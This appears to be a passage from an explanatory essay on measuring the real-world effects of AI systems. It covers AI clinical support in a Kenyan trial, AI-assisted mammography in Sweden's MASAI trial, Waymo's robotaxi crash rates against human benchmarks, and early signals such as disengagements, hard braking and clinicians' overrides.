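7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a fall from 2% to 1.6%, this gives about 17,300 patients per group. Patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information than a patient chosen independently. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied by 1.5 to allow for this, which brings the total for both groups to about 52,000 patients, more than five times as many as they enrolled. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still. The sponsor hired two academics to examine extending the trial. They estimated that detecting modest differences in such outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients, and the trial's organisers decided not to extend it.

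### No effect, too few patients or the wrong outcome

The tool may not have helped. Reviewers saw an improvement in the records, but it did not appear in several decisions that the researchers could check more directly. Officers with AI prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, and those without it to 79%. In the AI group, six of the 30 patients who received a malaria drug had no positive test, compared with seven of 29 in the other group. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, but officers may have prescribed cheaper drugs without making better choices.

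Perhaps the AI tool helped a little, but the trial was too small to establish it. If the true odds ratio were 0.77, a trial of this size would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. Several things may also have narrowed the difference between the groups. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, officers in the same clinic could exchange ideas, and some in the group without AI may have learned from the tool during the earlier study.

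Or perhaps treatment failure within 14 days was the wrong thing to measure. One of the researchers points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care have illnesses that get better without treatment. Even much better reasoning may therefore barely change how they fare. Other benefits take years to appear. A patient whose high blood pressure is under control feels no different two weeks later, but is less likely to have a stroke.

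This last explanation can excuse almost any disappointing result. It is more convincing when the tool has at least changed the decisions that would lead to the later benefit, and the trial provides little evidence of that. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults in the AI group and 5.5% in the group without AI, and they started treatment in a slightly smaller share of the new cases in the AI group. Chance could account for both differences, but neither suggests that the AI group will have fewer strokes.

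The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, since even the favourable end of its interval is less than a halving. It can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. The better-rated notes are evidence that clinicians made better decisions, or at least recorded them better, but they don't show whether patients were healthier.

### Interval cancers in the MASAI trial

MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, had ten times as many participants and an outcome that depends less on judgement. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI. The AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a woman's images, and the software also marked suspicious areas. The researchers excluded 19 women and counted the interval cancers among the rest, including any diagnosed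 within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

A count of cancers found at screening is a weaker check than a count of interval cancers because it depends on the screening process. Radiologists who recall more women will usually find more tumours, including some that would never have caused symptoms. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary surgery and drugs. An interval cancer is found after the screening result, usually because the woman notices a symptom, so the AI cannot lower the interval cancer count by flagging more harmless tumours. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive and more deadly than those found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*.

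The cancer detection rates below come from Sánchez's account of an earlier analysis of the same trial.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity is larger than chance would easily explain, but it does not mean that the AI prevented many interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that were found at screening. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening and about 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had as many interval cancers as the standard group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

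Because the researchers assigned women at random, the standard group should have had a similar number of hidden tumours. If each of the 75 extra detections had prevented an interval cancer, the gap between the groups would have been far larger than 11. The interval The ASCO Post gives for the difference extends to 0.70 fewer per 1,000 women, or about 37 cancers, so even the most favourable figure accounts for only about half of the extra detections. The others may have been slow-growing tumours that would have been found at a later screen, or tumours that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, is more hopeful because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Those features make early detection of dangerous cancers plausible, but a small invasive tumour might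 also never have caused symptoms.

Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". It is probably the best measure available after two years. But as Sánchez notes, none of the trial's three analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint.

### What non-inferiority means

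A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the standard one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Gommers and colleagues set the margin at 20%, so they would accept an interval cancer rate up to 1.2 times the standard group's. At the standard group's rate of 1.76 per 1,000, that allows about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' rates was 1.18, just below the limit, so the AI passed.

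Passing such a test is useful because the AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%, so a screening programme short of radiologists might adopt it even if it found no more cancers. Whether 35 extra cancers per 100,000 women would be acceptable in return is a value judgement.

A non-inferiority result does not show that the AI is better, or that the two methods are equally good. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% fall in interval cancers a clinically relevant improvement. The trial cannot support that, because chance could explain the difference. Gommers and colleagues thought the results suggested a possible benefit, but wrote that the trial "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an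 Impact in Reducing*, 2026). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but chance could explain these differences too.

The Kenyan trial set no such margin in advance. The upper end of its interval for treatment failure was 1.08, so it would have met a 20% margin, but a margin chosen after the results are known is much weaker evidence because it can be picked to fit the data. For death or hospital admission, the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94. The trial found no sign that AI Consult harmed patients, but it could not exclude a near doubling of the odds of these rare events.

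## Collision rates as a check on self-driving cars

Researchers in the Swedish mammography trial assigned women to two groups at random, so they could compare the groups. Nobody randomly assigns car journeys to computers and people, so anyone judging a self-driving car's crash record has to build the comparison group afterwards from statistics about human drivers. The result can change a great deal depending on how they build it.

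Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and regularly publishes updated crash and mileage data. The latest release covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) dates the release to late September 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
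|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so the doubts are about how Waymo counted the crashes, measured the miles and chose the human drivers for comparison.

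### Which crashes count

NHTSA's federal definition of a crash covers any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Until June 2025, companies had to report even the slightest contact, and one report concerned a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if someone was hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even those crashes, so comparing the two counts directly could make a safe robotaxi look dangerous.

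Waymo avoids most of this problem by comparing crashes that involved an injury or an airbag, which both sets of records include. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. For serious injuries, it relies on the police report rather than its own account.

Waymo's crash rate leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records of human crashes don't include such cars either. That keeps the two counts consistent, but if a robotaxi made two other cars swerve into each other, the crash would not be counted.

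### Crashes and crashed cars

Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But two cars crashed, so the rate of crashed cars is 1 per 100 miles.

Now suppose a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet. The fleet's record shows one crash in 100 miles. Compared with the human rate of 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, the robotaxi seems to crash twice as often as people do, although it drove as far before its crash as each human driver did. The comparison is wrong because the human mileage includes both cars in the collision, while the fleet's mileage includes only its own.

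A fair benchmark therefore counts crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) lists at least three earlier comparisons that wrongly used the first rate. All the rates below count crashed vehicles, even where they are called crash rates.

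### The miles, and who reports them

*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crash count in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crashes per mile fell, a drop that the raw count alone would not have shown.

Some companies prefer to report miles between crashes, which is the inverse of the crash rate but is easy to misread. Suppose one system averages a million miles between crashes where human drivers average 750,000, and another averages 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both systems go 250,000 miles further between crashes than human drivers, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

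Waymo's mileage excludes trips with a test driver, who might have prevented a crash by taking over. Waymo reports the mileage itself, and its employees wrote most of the studies that use it. But the injury rate would equal the human benchmark only if Waymo's cars had driven about 48 million miles instead of the reported 271 million. California's utilities regulator also collects data on Waymo's rides and miles in the state, which would make an overstatement that large harder to hide.

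A company could improve its rate more simply by leaving out crashes. This is a realistic worry, because NHTSA penalised another robotaxi company, Cruise, for not fully reporting a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo publishes the federal report number of each crash it counts, so outsiders can check how it classified them. They can't see crashes that nobody reported, but this is mainly a risk for light scrapes.

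Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. A company with a good record has more reason to publish, so Waymo's results are weak evidence of how safe the others are. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all of whom work for Waymo, urges other developers to release their mileage and calls for independent researchers to have access to the data. Waymo would probably benefit from the comparison, but it is hard to see how anyone could make one without that data.

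### Human drivers on the same streets

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and official mileage in the counties where Waymo's cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles, and they leave out freeways because Waymo has driven few miles there. The human rate of injury crashes varies greatly by location, at 1.95 per million miles in the Phoenix benchmark and 6.71 in the San Francisco one.

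Streets within a city also differ. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in a quiet district and six in a busy one, and do three-quarters of their driving in the quiet district. Their average is 3. A robotaxi that does three-quarters of its driving in the busy district should be compared with

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5

crashes per million miles. If the robotaxi's own rate is 4, it looks worse than people by the city average and better than people on the streets it actually uses.

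Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each by the miles its cars drove there. During early testing in San Francisco, the cars drove mostly where human crash rates were below the county average. After the commercial launch, they moved into busier areas, and the appropriate benchmark rose to more than 30% above that average.

The adjustment does not account for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, and robotaxis may do a larger share of their driving then than most people do. If so, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it looks. But official mileage figures don't record the hour, so the researchers can't correct for it.

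Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of those with an injury. Waymo therefore divides the police-reported injury rate by the share that people do report:

2.56 / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 3.77

The 2.56 is calculated from Waymo's published 3.77 by removing the correction. Without the correction, Waymo's injury rate would be 74% below the human rate instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate with no confidence interval, and it may be wrong for any particular city. But the main conclusion does not depend on the correction, because Waymo does not apply it to airbag crashes or serious injuries, where the differences are at least as large.

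A more fundamental objection is that the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That makes it suitable for judging whether replacing the average human driver with Waymo's software makes the streets safer, but not whether the software drives as well as a sober, careful person. Nobody can calculate that person's crash rate directly, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Excluding impaired and inattentive driving would have to lower the benchmark injury rate by 82% for it to equal Waymo's. Excluding drunk drivers alone would probably not lower it that much, but excluding every lapse of attention might come much closer.

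Insurance data give some idea of how much the result depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars in general. They had 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety equipment. The second comparison addresses the objection that Waymo's cars are simply newer, but not the objection that the human figures include drunk drivers.

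### How certain the figures are

The rates in Waymo's release imply about 80 airbag crashes. A rough margin of error for a count is twice its square root, so this one could plausibly lie between 62 and 98, or 0.23 to 0.36 crashes per million miles. Even the upper rate is less than a quarter of the human rate of 1.61.

The rule does not work for serious injuries because there were only about three such crashes, against 58 expected at the human rate. The exact method Waymo uses for its rates gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 for a count of three, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. A few more cases could appear, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Deaths are even rarer, and Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare them separately.

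These intervals allow only for chance. If the benchmark uses the wrong streets or the wrong correction for unreported crashes, the true difference could lie outside them.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, applied this method to the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. It was the first study of a driverless fleet with enough data for statistical conclusions about airbag crashes and serious injuries. It also divided the crashes into 11 types, to check whether the cars did badly in any of them despite a good average. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers, with an interval from 87% to 99%. No type was significantly more frequent than for human drivers, although there may have been too few crashes of the rarer types to tell.

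Peer review means that outside experts thought the method was sound and the conclusions followed from the data. Reviewers do not audit the mileage or search for missing crashes.

The newer figures have a similar pattern. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Usually another vehicle runs into the robotaxi, but a car that brakes unexpectedly can contribute to a rear-end crash without being legally at fault. This is a good reason to count crashes regardless of blame.

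Waymo's published rate also pools many versions of its software. If an update doubled the injury rate and the company used it for 10 million miles, it would cause about seven extra injury crashes. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.70, a change too small for anyone to notice.

Waymo replies that its mileage has grown so fast that recent driving dominates the total, and it did drive nearly four-fifths of the 271 million miles after January 2025. It also says that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it tests each new version by other methods before release. So the crash rate is a check on Waymo's cars in general, while evidence about the latest version's safety comes mostly from those other tests. Outsiders can't easily split the data by version, because the version names may be confidential.

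### The insurance institute's count

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, published its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding an estimate of them to the human total. The IIHS researchers instead removed the robotaxi crashes that a human driver would not have reported.

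The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from several companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many described the same crash, because a company had filed updates or two companies had each reported it. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as when the arm of a parking gate hit a car. They also excluded two that had no usable description, which left 736.

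For each of these, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which can make a trivial bump costly. A crash in which an airbag deployed always counted. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers assumed there would probably have been no police report. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they settled on an answer. They classed 80 crashes as reportable, 79 as "maybe" and 577 as not reportable. To be cautious, they counted every "maybe" as reportable, which gave 159 reportable crashes, or 22% of the total.

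Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of the 159 crashes. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06, with an interval from 60% to 75%.

The mix of cities made almost no difference to the comparison. The human average gives a lot of weight to Los Angeles, where people drive a great deal and Waymo had driven little, which could have distorted the result in the same way as the uneven clinics in the Kenyan trial. But applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles there gives about 192 expected crashes, and Waymo's 64 crashes are 67% below that.

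The researchers' judgements about what people would report matter much more. Counting all 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in their sample would have given a rate of about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Counting only the 25 they were confident about would have given 0.5, which is 88% below the human rate. The higher rate is plainly unfair to Waymo because it includes bumps that human drivers rarely report. Waymo would only match human drivers if the researchers had misjudged well over 100 crashes, all in its favour.

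Teoh and colleagues also checked their classifications against mentions of the police in the federal records. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes classed as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of those classed as "not reportable", so the sorting was reasonable. They also take these figures as a sign that they counted too many crashes against the robotaxis, but that is less clear. The "not reportable" group was so large that the percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement altogether, slightly more than the 159 they counted. Perhaps the police are more likely to attend a minor crash when one of the cars has no driver.

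### Why the two analyses differ

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Main comparison | Injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes | All crashes a person would report |
| Unreported human crashes | Added to the human injury rate | Similar robotaxi crashes removed |
| Human drivers | Same counties, weighted towards Waymo's streets | Whole urban areas |
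| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and human | 0.67 and 3.77 | 0.28 and 1.49 |

The figures of 82% and 68% measure different things, because most of the crashes in the IIHS comparison injured nobody. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figure is 81%, close to the 82%, although the robotaxi and human crash rates behind it are each less than half of Waymo's. The IIHS researchers removed minor injuries that a person might not have reported, which lowers the robotaxi rate, and they did not add missing crashes to the human rate. They also put seven Waymo crashes with an unknown level of injury in a separate category. Including the unknown cases for both robotaxis and humans makes the difference about 75%.

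The analyses disagree most about San Francisco. The IIHS researchers found a difference of only 35% there, probably mainly because of which human drivers they used for comparison. Their benchmark covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly within San Francisco itself. In the wider area, people had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71, or about 4.6 without its correction for unreported crashes.

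Waymo's benchmark better estimates what human drivers would have done on the same streets. The IIHS researchers acknowledge the mismatch but chose an area where official mileage was easy to obtain. Their benchmark is simpler and leaves less room for choices that might favour Waymo, but it probably understates the company's advantage in San Francisco.

The 35% is also uncertain because it comes from 25 crashes. By the rough rule, the true difference could be anywhere from about 9% to 61%. The official human mileage for the area also rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024, possibly because of a data error, and this rise lowered the human crash rate from 2.72 to 2.03 per million miles. Waymo's 2024 rate was 31% below the human rate for that year, but 48% below the human rate for 2023. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes in about half a million miles.

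Both analyses also have to account for robotaxis often being empty. In California, Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An empty car has nobody inside to injure, so it will have fewer injury crashes even if it drives no better.

In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car, and six of those (19%) caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes (45%) involving an occupied car. If the percentage had been as high for empty cars as for occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's rate would have been about 66% below the human one instead of 75%. So the empty cars explain some of the difference between Waymo and human drivers, but not most of it. Waymo also points out that airbags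 deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes show much the same reduction as its injury crashes.

Empty cars expose fewer people to crashes, which some people may consider a benefit. But they also add traffic, and a crash rate per mile does not include the harm from additional miles. If robotaxis had 80% fewer crashes per mile than the cars they replaced but drove five times as far, there would be as many crashes as before.

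### Federal crash reports

Both analyses rely on crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021. A company must report a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so the company must still report the crash if a person took control at the last moment. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting rules in an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies with self-driving cars now have five days to report a crash in which somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. They report less serious crashes by the middle of the following month, but if the damage is likely to be $1,000 or less, they have to report one only when the self-driving car hit something or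 was the only vehicle involved. Two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information about it, although NHTSA still warns that some of its totals count a crash more than once.

A fall in the number of reports after June 2025 would therefore not show that the cars had become safer. Companies still have to report every airbag crash and serious injury, but they may not have to report every minor injury. If another driver hits a stationary robotaxi, does $500 of damage and gets a sore neck, the amended order does not appear to require a report. Waymo describes every crash with an alleged injury as reportable, so it may report such cases anyway, and few injury crashes are likely to do so little damage. But this possible exemption applies when somebody else hits the robotaxi, and such crashes account for many of Waymo's injury crashes.

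The amendment should reduce the number of trivial reports that researchers have to remove, but there may soon be too many of the rest to read. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on self-driving cars (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026), while the three IIHS researchers sorted fewer than 1,700 records covering three and a half years. The researchers call their method unsustainable and want NHTSA to keep one main record per crash, use the same injury scale as the police and require companies to report their mileage each month.

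NHTSA has declined to require companies to report mileage. It considers the crash reports an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. That may be enough to find a faulty braking system, but it leaves the public without a crash rate for any company that doesn't publish one. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

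The rules may change again. The current order expires in April 2028, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation. The Office of Management and Budget lists a separate proposal for NHTSA to choose measures to predict and track the safety of self-driving cars.

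## Interventions, overrides and other signals that arrive before the outcome

Injury crashes are too rare for judging a software update quickly, so a measure that predicted crashes would be valuable. At Waymo's published rate, its cars would have about seven injury crashes in 10 million miles, and chance alone could make that two or twelve. An event a hundred times as frequent would occur about 670 times over the same distance, with a margin of error of only 8%. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the fleet drove about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that pace, a rise of a fifth in the more frequent event would be clear within five weeks, while injury crashes would have to rise by about three-quarters to be clear in the same time.

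An early signal is a measurement that overseers use in place of the outcome because it arrives first. Examples are how often a car brakes hard, how often a test driver takes the wheel and how often a doctor rejects an AI's advice. The last two are interventions, in which a person takes over from, corrects or overrides an AI system. All of these are easy to count, but it is hard to know whether a change in the count means a change in the number of people who get hurt.

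### When a signal can stand in for the outcome

Medical researchers call an early signal that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate endpoint. For example, drug trials often measure blood pressure in place of strokes, because strokes take years to appear. The statistician Ross Prentice set out the standard condition for a valid surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must run through the signal. If blood pressure met this condition, a doctor who knew a patient's blood pressure could estimate stroke risk just as well without knowing whether the patient had taken the drug.

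Correlation between the signal and the outcome isn't enough. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and many prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*.

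The trial included only patients in whom a drug had already eliminated at least 80% of extra heartbeats. The researchers randomly assigned 755 of them to the drug and 743 to a placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the harmless extra beats but apparently set off fatal rhythms by another route, which counting extra beats could not detect.

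For an AI system, a software change plays the role of the drug. A signal that tracked crashes well under last year's version may not track them under this year's, particularly if the developers were trying to improve the signal. Establishing that Prentice's condition holds requires measuring the outcome as well, so an early signal can reduce waiting between checks against the outcome, but it can't replace those checks.

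Few signals capture all of a change's effect on the outcome, even in medicine. One that captures most of it may still be good enough for deciding whether to pause an update, where a false alarm does little harm, but it is a weaker basis for announcing that a system is safe.

### Disengagements

In tests of self-driving vehicles, an intervention is called a disengagement. California defined a disengagement as a case where the technology failed and the self-driving mode switched off, or where safety required the test driver to take control immediately, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies testing in California had to report disengagements every year from 2014.

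The intervention rate depends on who is in the driver's seat and where the car goes, as well as on the software, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the software is good. In this invented example, the same software drives 10,000 miles three times.

| | Situations that look risky | Share in which the driver takes over | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed driver, easy route | 20 | One in four | 0.5 |
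| Cautious driver, easy route | 20 | All | 2.0 |
| Relaxed driver, hard route | 60 | One in four | 1.5 |

The cautious driver makes the software look four times as bad, and the hard route three times as bad. But the cautious driver is probably also preventing crashes. If a company told its test drivers to wait slightly longer before taking over, it would report fewer disengagements but might have more collisions, much as the heart drugs reduced extra heartbeats but increased deaths.

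Khattak, Fontaine and Smith analysed Californian disengagements and crashes together in *Exploratory investigation of disengagements and crashes in autonomous vehicles under mixed traffic*. They found that software failures and the actions of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely, and concluded that disengagements are part of how the cars stay safe. They also found that cars disengaged less often as the technology matured. This is consistent with improving software, but a disengagement count alone can't rule out easier routes or drivers who were less quick to take over.

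*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), an announcement from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes the disengagement reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also covered only testing, so Waymo's commercial service was exempt. Nearly half of the nine million test miles in the last report had no driver on board to take over. The reports were not especially early either, since a disengagement in December 2024 went into an annual report that the DMV released in February 2026, about 14 months later.

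### What California collects instead

On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that drop disengagement reports. Companies must now report crashes and police notices of traffic violations, among other things.

| Measure | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction stops the software from driving reliably, and the test driver takes over | Testing with a driver, and commercial service |
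| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing and commercial service |
| Hard braking | The car brakes harder than a set threshold | Testing only |
| Mileage | Miles driven in self-driving mode | Testing and commercial service |

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains why the department no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety. The department accepted companies' argument that disengagements, immobilisations and system failures largely describe the same situations, and that disengagements have the weakest connection to safety because drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons. The companies were right about the problem, although they had an obvious interest in ending reports that could embarrass them.

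Malfunctions deserve separate attention because they can lead far more directly to a crash than a nervous driver's precaution does. In October 2021, software in a Pony.ai test car misread a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location and shut itself down. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly paper.

Under the narrower definition, it is unclear whether a test driver's takeover counts as a malfunction when the software is working normally but is about to make a bad decision. The old rule would have counted the takeover if safety required it. Under the new rule, the company makes the first judgement about what to report, and it will sometimes be tempted to call a near disaster a routine takeover.

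Immobilisations can also rise without any change in the software. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In December 2025, a large power cut turned off traffic lights in the city, and Waymo's cars stopped in the road. The power cut did expose a weakness, and Waymo has since updated its software to handle such blackouts better. A simple count would not distinguish the two events, but the reports have to include details that help distinguish them, such as how long the car was stopped and whether several cars from the same company stopped at once.

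The hard-braking threshold is more exact. On roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, a company must report an event if the car's speed falls by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while it decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared (roughly half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. The department chose these criteria partly to avoid counting sensible manoeuvres that might mislead the public, and partly because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. But they also exclude braking on slower residential streets, where a car may have to brake for a child.

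Companies must also report what kind of object triggered the braking, how far away it was and how quickly the car was approaching it. These details matter more than the count because they help distinguish a car that stopped for a cyclist from one that stopped for a plastic bag. The department dropped a proposal to make companies explain what caused each event after companies said this would take too much manual work.

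Mileage may be the most useful addition. Companies have to report it monthly, so the public could eventually have rates for companies that have published only crash counts or nothing.

### Near misses and hard braking

The best evidence that near misses predict crashes comes from human drivers. For the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, published in 2006, researchers at Virginia Tech fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors and recorded about a year of ordinary driving. They captured 761 near crashes and 69 crashes with complete data, or about 11 near crashes for every crash. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) found that crashes and near crashes in these records tended to rise and fall together, and found no sign that their causes differed. But estimates based on near crashes tended to understate how dangerous a risk factor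 was. Most of the crashes were minor, so the data provide little evidence about deaths.

It is uncertain whether this carries over to self-driving cars. People often brake hard because they noticed something late, whereas software may do so because it detected a hazard immediately or misclassified a shadow as one. The number of hard stops per crash could therefore be quite different for software and could change with each version.

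Hard braking can also cause crashes. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating Cruise's robotaxis after complaints that they braked inappropriately and other vehicles ran into them. The agency closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise recalled the software. A study cited in the California State Assembly paper found that 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Sudden braking didn't necessarily cause these collisions, because cars waiting at junctions also get hit from behind.

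An inappropriate hard stop is therefore part of the harm as well as a signal of it. But reducing hard braking could still make a car more dangerous. For example, an update might make the software slower to brake for objects it can't identify. Hard stops and rear-end crashes would become less frequent, but the car would occasionally hit a pedestrian for whom the old version would have stopped. Anyone who watched only the braking data would approve the update. The details about each object would help to reveal the problem only if someone also looked for occasions when the car should have braked and didn't, which a list of braking events doesn't include.

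### Clinicians' overrides

A doctor who rejects an AI's advice is doing much the same as a test driver who takes the wheel, and hospitals can count such overrides within hours. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinical officers' notes during a visit, provides good evidence against treating every override as an error by the AI.

Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, which it gives when it judges that something in the notes is wrong or could harm the patient. The experts rated the AI's advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. They were neutral on 40 and considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

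Even the override rate depends on a definition. It is 23% if only complete rejections count, and about 80% if partial ones do too.

Neither figure is close to the AI's error rate as judged by the experts, who did not rate 82 pieces of advice as safe. Even if all 82 were among the 232 that clinicians completely overrode, the other 150 were safe and appropriate. So about 65% or more of the complete overrides did not point to bad advice.

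The experts also judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions (71.6%) to be unjustified. The 1,000 include decisions to follow the AI, but clinicians followed its advice fully only 195 times, so at least 521 of the unjustified decisions must have been full or partial rejections.

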